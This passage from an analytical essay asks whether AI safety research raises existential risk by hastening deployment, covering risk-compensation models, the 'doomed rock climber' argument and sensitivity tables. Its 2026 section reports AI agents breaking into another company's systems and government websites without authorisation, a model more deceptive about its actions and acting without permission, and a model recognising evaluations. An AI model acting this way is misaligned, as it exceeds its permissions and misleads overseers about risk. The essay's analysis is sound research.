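Binder warns that publishing a safety technique can therefore increase existential risk, because it may bring the danger below what a self-interested government accepts while leaving it above what humanity should accept. But suppose the technique cuts the risk from 13% to 10%. Without it, the government would have waited about two and a half years and then deployed at 10% anyway. The technique raises the risk only if somebody would have used those years to stop the deployment or make the government more cautious, as in the model where each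 extra year brings a chance of a halt.

Extra safety work can also raise the risk with no misjudgement and no outside politics. Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, considers a developer that chooses how far to push capabilities, C, given the amount of safety work, S, that others have done. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). Catastrophe is worth zero to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without AI. It maximises

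e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which gives C = S − k whenever S is larger than k.

If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, so it raises capabilities exactly in step with safety work and the chance of survival stays at about 37%. This is the threshold model with a threshold of 63%. If k is positive, more safety work makes survival less likely. With k = 1 and S = 1, the developer builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. Doubling S makes AI worth building, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. Doubling S again lowers it to 47%.

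The result depends on the developer always having more to gain from greater capabilities. If C can't go above 3, further safety work eventually stops leading the developer to increase capabilities, and survival recovers to 69% at S = 8 and about 90% at S = 30. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, though, better safety made each flight less dangerous because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

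Outside AI, researchers have found strong compensation in NASCAR racing, where a slightly faster car is much more likely to win, but many studies of other fields have found little or none. Trammell suspects that compensation is usually partial. Compensation also takes time, so a safety improvement protects people until developers respond to it.

The racing example suggests that competition can either keep the release date fixed, which preserves the whole safety gain, or make a small lead so valuable that developers use all of the gain to release sooner. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, concludes that serious risk compensation can happen without competition but that competition often makes it worse. This matches the competitive pressure in Gan's model.

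One commenter on Trammell's essay objected that developers can offset safety gains by releasing sooner only if they are holding back to begin with. If a developer is already going as fast as it can, the commenter argued, safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance that this would change.

### The doomed rock climber

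The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can do harm by postponing failure. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

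1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

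It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Suppose the first failure has a 10% chance of causing extinction without a safety measure, and a 30% chance with it, because the system is more powerful by then. If failure is certain either way, the measure raises the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. To break even, it would need a two-thirds chance of preventing failure altogether.

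Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which is how an optimist would reject the first premise. First, safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and off-switches, which limits how reliable they can be. Second, near-perfect safety gets disproportionately harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without any. Third, if AI improves both safety and the power to do harm, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage the later it comes. These are good reasons to expect failure eventually if AI keeps getting more powerful, but they are weaker if people stop at some level and keep improving the safety of what they already have.

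Others would try to limit the damage from a failure, like a net under the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles apply, and that damage control can also delay a failure or make its timing more variable, which is harmful when late failures are much worse. They concede that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage. For example, handles fixed to the cliff make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab, so they could be worth installing even if she climbs higher.

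A third group of objections concerns more than the first failure. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider the second claim a reckless gamble, and answer the first by saying that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while AI companies keep their models and chips after an accident. If the companies in the example above resume after a survivable early failure and later face the 30% risk anyway, the total risk without the safety measure is 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%. That is more than 30%, so the measure is worth having. The argument against it works only if a survivable early failure has more than about a one in four chance of ending AI development for good.

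The hardest objection for them assumes that catastrophe is inevitable. They imagine a terrorist who will destroy a town and a city, but plans to attack a village first. Saving the village would make his first attack larger, because it would hit the town or the city instead, but obviously we should still save it. They accept that AI could be like this, but reply that doom isn't certain and that apparent safety could attract funding that brings catastrophe sooner.

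Given that answer, their argument is weakest for a pessimist. If extinction risk is already 95%, postponing the first failure can add at most 5 percentage points, and if doing so also postpones the catastrophe, everybody lives longer. They note that the argument stops applying once a failure would already be as bad as possible. It is strongest for someone who expects a smaller disaster soon and thinks it would stop AI development.

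Forum commenters replying to Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the main safety measure Yudkowsky advocates is a halt, which is nothing like chalk. The paper's conclusion is compatible with a halt, since Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence. Commenters also argue that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If developers aren't waiting for one, the third premise is doubtful.

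In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that a related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems will enter destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form conflicting goals. If Svarc is right, it is also harder to defend the claim that failure is certain, although an accident could kill 10,000 people without any conflict of goals.

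### What happened to releases in 2026

OpenAI's decisions about its coming model Astra show that safety findings can delay a release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model with such abilities can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

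OpenAI had also been alarmed by an internal hacking test in which its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, and reports that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also admits that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. In the threshold model's terms, the incident turned overlooked risk into perceived risk, and the developer slowed down.

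The delay ended when the safeguards improved. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the rollout had begun by 3 September. Better safeguards therefore brought forward the release of OpenAI's most capable model, as the threshold model predicts.

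It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was real. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. A test based on a known accident is useful, but a developer would expect apparent safety to improve faster than actual safety on such a test, because everyone knows which fault to fix.

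Only 27 days passed between the August announcement and the rollout. Even if a new technique had eliminated that delay and brought dangerous AI 27 days sooner, the loss would have been about 0.07 points at c = 1 and 0.37 points at c = 5. A project that removed half a point of risk would still have been worthwhile. The same project would have done more harm than good at a rate of two points a month, which Gan's scenario gives for the final stage before superhuman AI.

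Later that month OpenAI cancelled a release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents accessed government websites without authorisation. These decisions are hard to explain if competition alone determines release dates.

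The bar for GPT-6.1 seems to have been partly relative, since OpenAI objected that the model had got worse in two respects. If each model has to behave at least as well as the last, rather than meet a fixed threshold, research that improves one model also raises the standard for the next, and developers can't use the whole gain to release sooner. This protection depends on the tests, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers perceived risk without lowering actual risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6.2 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when OpenAI was testing it.

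OpenAI also has strong reasons to release. Fortune (2026) reports that it considers sales of AI for defence against hackers a critical source of revenue, even though it gave only a few partners full access to Astra's hacking abilities at first. Still, its two delays in two months make it plausible that safety decides its release dates more than 40% of the time, which is enough to make research harmful if it looks much better than it is. OpenAI's record is weak evidence about other companies, and the same research would probably help if a company showed no such restraint.

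A system can also do damage before any customer uses it, so release dates don't capture all of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's testing environment. That kind of risk depends on when a developer allows training to continue. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, so better safeguards brought forward the next model as well as the release of the current one.

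## How easily the verdict changes

The pessimist's strongest objection to the example project comes from the life-years model with ordinary lifespans. In that model, gaining half a percentage point of safety doesn't make up for the half-year of life that he expects almost everyone to lose, and the average person ends up 100 days worse off. But he could be wrong about any of the inputs, and some errors would matter much more than others.

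### Changing one input at a time

Once lost preparation has a price, the change in expected life-years per person is

(d − c·t)(R + t) − p·t,

where R is the number of years an average survivor has left after AI arrives. The pessimist starts from p = 95%, d = 0.5 points, t = half a year, R = 40 and c = 0. Each row below changes one of these and leaves the other four alone.

| Input | Values | Change in life per person | Sign flips at |
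|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe estimate, p | 20%, 50%, 95%, 99% | +37, −17, −100, −107 days | 40.5% |
| Risk reduction, d | 0.05, 0.5, 2 points | −166, −100, +122 days | 1.17 points |
| Time removed, t | one week, half a year, one year | +66, −100, −272 days | 11 weeks |
| Years per survivor, R | 40, 1,400, all future generations | −100 days, +6.8 years, about +5,000 years | about 95 years |
| Risk price of time, c | 0, 1, 2 points a year | −100, −173, −247 days | no flip |

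The 1,400-year figure also counts people whom an earlier AI would save from dying of other causes. The figure for future generations assumes that humanity keeps its present size for a million years.

Years per survivor has by far the largest effect, but the pessimist's verdict is easiest to change through t. He would only have to replace a deliberately high figure with an ordinary one, since Christiano's estimate for the whole ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Changing the verdict through p would mean giving up most of his pessimism, by lowering p from 95% to 40%. Changing it through d would mean believing the project is more than twice as effective. The verdict never changes in the last row because the project is already harmful at c = 0. It would change only if each lost year made the world about 1.3 points safer.

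### Why the table misleads

The effect of c depends on R, because the formula multiplies lost safety by the years that survivors have left. From this starting point, c hardly matters, as the last row shows. But if survivors live 1,400 years, raising c from 0 to 2 turns a gain of 6.8 years into a loss of 7.2. If future generations count, the same change turns a gain of about 5,000 years into an equally large loss.

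This is a well-known fault of changing one input at a time. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers that put a value on the freedom to delay or change an investment, and found that most relied too heavily on this method. They point out that the method misses joint effects even in a formula as simple as quantity times price.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the problem. If the range of each input is one edge of a box, changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. With three inputs, every point reached lies inside a sphere that fills about half the box. With ten, the sphere fills 0.25% of it. With the five inputs here, it would fill about 16%.

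The alternative is to try every combination of the values in the table. There are 324, of which the table covers only 12. The example project is worthwhile in 194 of the 324, or 60%. This isn't the probability that the project is good, because nobody thinks all the combinations are equally likely. But trying them all allows a fairer comparison of the inputs.

| Input | Worthwhile at the lowest value | Worthwhile at the highest value |
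|---|---|---|
| Time removed, t | 95% of combinations | 35% |
| Risk price of time, c | 84% | 42% |
| Risk reduction, d | 43% | 84% |
| Years per survivor, R | 43% | 67% |
| Catastrophe estimate, p | 68% | 54% |

The catastrophe estimate affects the verdict least, although people argue about it most. It directly affects the verdict only through the time people lose before a catastrophe, which is small compared with centuries of life or the lives of future generations. If the project brings dangerous AI only a week sooner, it is worthwhile in 103 of 108 combinations. The five exceptions all combine the smallest risk reduction with ordinary lifespans.

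The ranking of the inputs depends on the range chosen for each one. The highest t in the table is 52 times the lowest, while the highest p is only about five times the lowest. For someone who is sure that t is between one and four weeks, the other inputs matter much more.

### Two kinds of pessimist

Six of the 324 combinations are impossible because their total risk exceeds 100%. They start at 99%, add two points for a lost year, and subtract half a point or less for the project. Many others are possible but odd, because a person's reasons for choosing one value usually affect which other values they would choose.

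Surveys give some evidence that certain beliefs about AI risk tend to go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, only a tenth of those invited. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. However, these beliefs are only loosely linked, and Field includes correlations as low as 0.25. Among 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026, those who expected AI sooner gave higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only about 0.25 in magnitude, so differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

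Suppose one pessimist puts p at 95% because he thinks alignment is very hard. He agrees with the moderate about the quality of the research and of everyone else's preparation, and both measure that quality in log-odds. The moderate has d = 0.5 and c = 0.2. At 95%, the same change in log-odds shifts the probability by only about 30% as many percentage points as it does at the moderate's p, so this pessimist has d = 0.15 and c = 0.06.

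A second pessimist reaches 95% because he thinks dangerous AI is two years away. The 5% speed-up takes half a year off a ten-year timeline but only five weeks off a two-year one. If safety depends on long chains of research that nobody can finish in two years, losing a year also makes little difference, say 0.1 points.

| | Moderate | Alignment is very hard | AI is very near |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20% | 95% | 95% |
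| d | 0.5 points | 0.15 points | 0.5 points |
| t | half a year | half a year | five weeks |
| c | 0.2 points a year | 0.06 points a year | 0.1 points a year |
| Change in survival | +0.4 points | +0.12 points | +0.49 points |
| Change in life per person, ordinary lifespans | +23 days | −156 days | +38 days |

The two pessimists give the same p but disagree about the project if only ordinary lifespans count. As Kozlova and Yeomans mention, a table of scenarios like this doesn't show which input caused the difference. Here the cause is t. If the second pessimist thought the project would remove half a year, his 38-day gain would become a 107-day loss.

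Each verdict also depends on an assumption that the pessimist could reasonably reject. The first pessimist assumes that extra time helps only through ordinary preparation. If he thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, most of his hope may lie in governments halting development. Even a 0.5% chance of a halt each year would raise c above 0.4, and that chance is close to the most that his 95% allows if AI is ten years away. Losing half a year would then reduce the chance of survival by at least 0.2 points, more than the research adds, so he should reject the project on survival alone.

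The second pessimist might think the last months before dangerous AI are the most valuable. In Gan's scenario, losing one of the final 18 months raises the risk from 75% to about 77%. If the same model is adjusted to a starting risk of 95%, each lost month adds about 0.8 points. Losing five weeks would then add about 0.9 points, and the project would do harm. So expecting AI soon lowers c if the necessary work takes decades, but raises it if the useful work happens at the end. His d may also be too high, since a result has to reach developers before it can help. If d were below about 0.24 points, he would reject the project even at c = 0.1.

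### Averaging over uncertainty about p

So far each judge has had a single value of p, but many people are torn between different views. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 99% or 50%, so her overall estimate is 74.5%. Suppose also that a project lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.10 in either case.

The project removes 2.5 percentage points of risk if the risk is 50% but only 0.1 if it is 99%, so on average it removes 1.3 points. The 50% case supplies 96% of that benefit. If she instead puts the average risk, 74.5%, into the formula, she gets about 1.9 points, which is too high.

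The error always goes in this direction when research lowers log-odds by a fixed amount that is small. The points removed are roughly k × p(1 − p), where k is the cut in log-odds, and if m is the average of p, then

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p.

The research achieves less on average when her estimates of the risk are more spread out. Here m(1 − m) is 0.19, and subtracting the variance of 0.06 leaves 0.13.

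Bostrom models a decision-maker's uncertainty about how dangerous a system is by giving equal weight to seven risk levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Cutting the log-odds by 0.10 lowers a 50% risk by 2.5 percentage points, but the average reduction across all seven levels is only about 1 point. More than four fifths of that reduction comes from the 20%, 50% and 80% levels.

So the research is worth most when the odds are closest to even, which is not always the most hopeful case. One forum writer asked 42 people about each step on the way to a catastrophe and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, even though their overall estimates were far higher. At 3%, the same research would reduce the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points. His conclusion depends on treating catastrophe as a series of uncertain steps that must all happen, so that one unlikely step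 makes the total risk small.

Using the average risk can also make a net loss look like a gain. Suppose the project lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by only 0.06, brings AI half a year sooner, and affects people with ordinary lifespans, with c = 0. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 99%, the project adds 130 days of life per person in the first case and takes away 172 in the second, an average loss of about 21 days. Using the average risk of 74.5% instead gives a gain of 35 days.

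If she could find out which case was true before starting, she would go ahead only in the hopeful one, turning a slightly harmful project into a good one with an average gain of 65 days. Bostrom similarly finds that when safety tests are available, the best policy is to launch superintelligence early after repeated passes and wait after failures. But the tests he assumes could rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and he notes that their value depends on whether decision-makers respond to the results. No test exists for the risk of the whole transition to advanced AI.

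The other inputs may also differ between the two cases. Suppose the research lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.10 in both, while losing half a year raises them by 0.05 in the doomed case and by 0.15 in the hopeful case, where people still have time to prepare. The average net change in log-odds is zero. Yet the project lowers the chance of survival by 1.25 points in the hopeful case and raises it by only 0.05 points in the doomed one, for an average loss of 0.6 points. Judging the project therefore requires knowing how much harm losing half a year does in the hopeful case.

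### What a number like 95% leaves out

A single probability can also hide how much a person doesn't know. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of existential catastrophe 250 times higher than a group of sceptics did. Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that some disagreement like this comes from using one number for different questions.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief in a star and the higher figure its Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

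The pessimist's 95% could mean that he has strong evidence for catastrophe and a little against it, with no ignorance. Belief and Plausibility are then both 95%. It could also mean that he has weak evidence of both kinds, 19% for and 1% against, and is ignorant about the other 80%. The evidence still favours catastrophe by 19 to 1, but Belief is 19% and Plausibility is 99%. If we treat these as rough limits on p, which Lohn warns isn't always legitimate, the life-years model's break-even point of 40.5% lies between them, so this pessimist has no firm verdict on the half-year project.

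If the project brings dangerous AI only two weeks sooner and c = 0, it adds at least 59 days of life per person, even if catastrophe is certain without it. The decision is therefore the same for every p, which weakens the objection that nobody can estimate p well.

That complaint is strongest when governments use the numbers to restrict people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. By that standard, a charity could use p to choose between research projects, but a government would need better grounds for banning one. The distinction isn't clear-cut, because a privately funded project that brings dangerous AI sooner puts everybody at risk.

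### A fixed rule or a separate estimate

Given so much uncertainty, researchers might do better to follow a simple rule than to estimate d, t and c for every project. Hendrycks argued for this in the January 2023 discussion with Christiano, citing the risk of self-deception, the uncertainty of the effects and the large incentives to build superhuman models. He thought researchers should in practice aim for minimal side effects on general capabilities, and that a field with many researchers needs a goal they can measure. A commenter on Soares's post similarly said that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a motivated person can argue for almost any conclusion.

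Christiano replied that the question should be treated quantitatively, and that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on side effects. In his view, following the rule would mean giving up realistic safety work for small delays. He thought the rule resembled deontology, an ethics of fixed duties, applied where "most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply".

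The two approaches give these answers for the example project and for a version that removes two weeks.

| Test | Half a year removed | Two weeks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, if the project raises general capabilities | reject | reject |
| Fixed rule, if it only raises revenue | allow | allow |
| Estimate, survival alone | accept if c is below 1 | accept if c is below 13 |
| Estimate, pessimist, ordinary lifespans | reject | accept if c is below about 11 |
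| Estimate, moderate, ordinary lifespans | accept if c is below 0.5 | accept if c is below about 12 |

The rule treats the two versions alike, although one removes 13 times as much time as the other. This supports Christiano's position. At c = 1, rejecting the two-week version gives up a 0.46 percentage point gain in the chance of survival to avoid a 0.04 point loss.

The rule also allows a project that brings dangerous AI half a year sooner through revenue alone. Hendrycks recognised that safety is commercially valuable and can hasten deployment, but he considered this a very small effect compared with working directly on capabilities. He added that worrying about every such effect would also count against discussing extinction, since even that draws attention and investment to AI. This is a fair reply to someone who wants researchers to avoid all side effects, but it is less convincing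 for a technique like RLHF, where much of the dispute concerns the money that a successful product brought in. RLHF would have warranted caution under the rule anyway, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on users' preferences across general tasks can amount to making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

Whether the rule is justified depends on how much researchers deceive themselves. At c = 1, the two-week version harms the chance of survival only if they have underestimated t, or overestimated d, by a factor of more than 13. For the pessimist with ordinary lifespans, underestimating t by a factor of about four is enough to justify the rule. Errors of that size are possible. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of between 2 and 16, and neither man had an obvious reason to be careless.

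The answer also depends on how common harmful projects are. Suppose c is 2, so the two-week version gains about 0.42 points and the half-year version loses 0.5. Suppose also that researchers approve every good project but persuade themselves to approve some harmful ones. If half of all proposals are harmful, judging case by case does better than rejecting everything unless researchers approve more than 85% of the harmful ones. If nine in ten are harmful, it does better only if they approve less than about 9% of the harmful ones. Christiano thinks that safety work seldom speeds AI up much, while Soares thinks that most research defended as helping alignment more than capabilities does more harm than good. They could therefore favor different rules even if they agreed about how honest researchers are.

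Rejecting everything is a harsh version of the rule, because researchers who give up one project can do another. If a harmless alternative has d = 0.45, it is slightly better than the two-week version at c = 2 and almost as good at c = 1. Hendrycks thinks there are plenty of such alternatives. Most research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, doesn't improve general capabilities, and it can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images. He also said he couldn't name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. Christiano's point about robustness is that more reliable products sell better. This also applies to honesty, because he considers confident false statements a major obstacle to selling AI.

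The rule may be most useful for redesigning projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model expresses the right amount of confidence) and honesty (whether it reports what it believes). Making a model more accurate advances capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. A team that follows this advice might keep most of its d and lose most of its t. It can check the effect on general capabilities with ordinary benchmarks, without first agreeing on p or c.

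A funder could also correct the estimates for optimism, for example by dividing every researcher's d by three and multiplying t by three. The two-week version would then have a d of 0.17 points and a t of six weeks, and on survival alone it would pass if c was below about 1.4. The half-year version would fail unless c was below about 0.1. The pessimist would now reject both versions when counting only ordinary lifespans. The factor of three is arbitrary, but a funder could adjust it by comparing researchers' past predictions with what happened.

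Neither side's position is absolute. A series of forum posts defending the rule accepts that there may be more reason to tolerate side effects if safety research ever becomes impossible without them. Christiano is much more sympathetic to caution when a project's first step is to build a more capable model. The two approaches also converge as dangerous AI gets closer. At Gan's figure of about two points a month, losing two weeks from the final stage does about 0.9 points of harm, so even the two-week version does more harm than good. A researcher who believes that this stage has begun, and that the work would shorten it, would reach the same verdict by calculation as by the rule.
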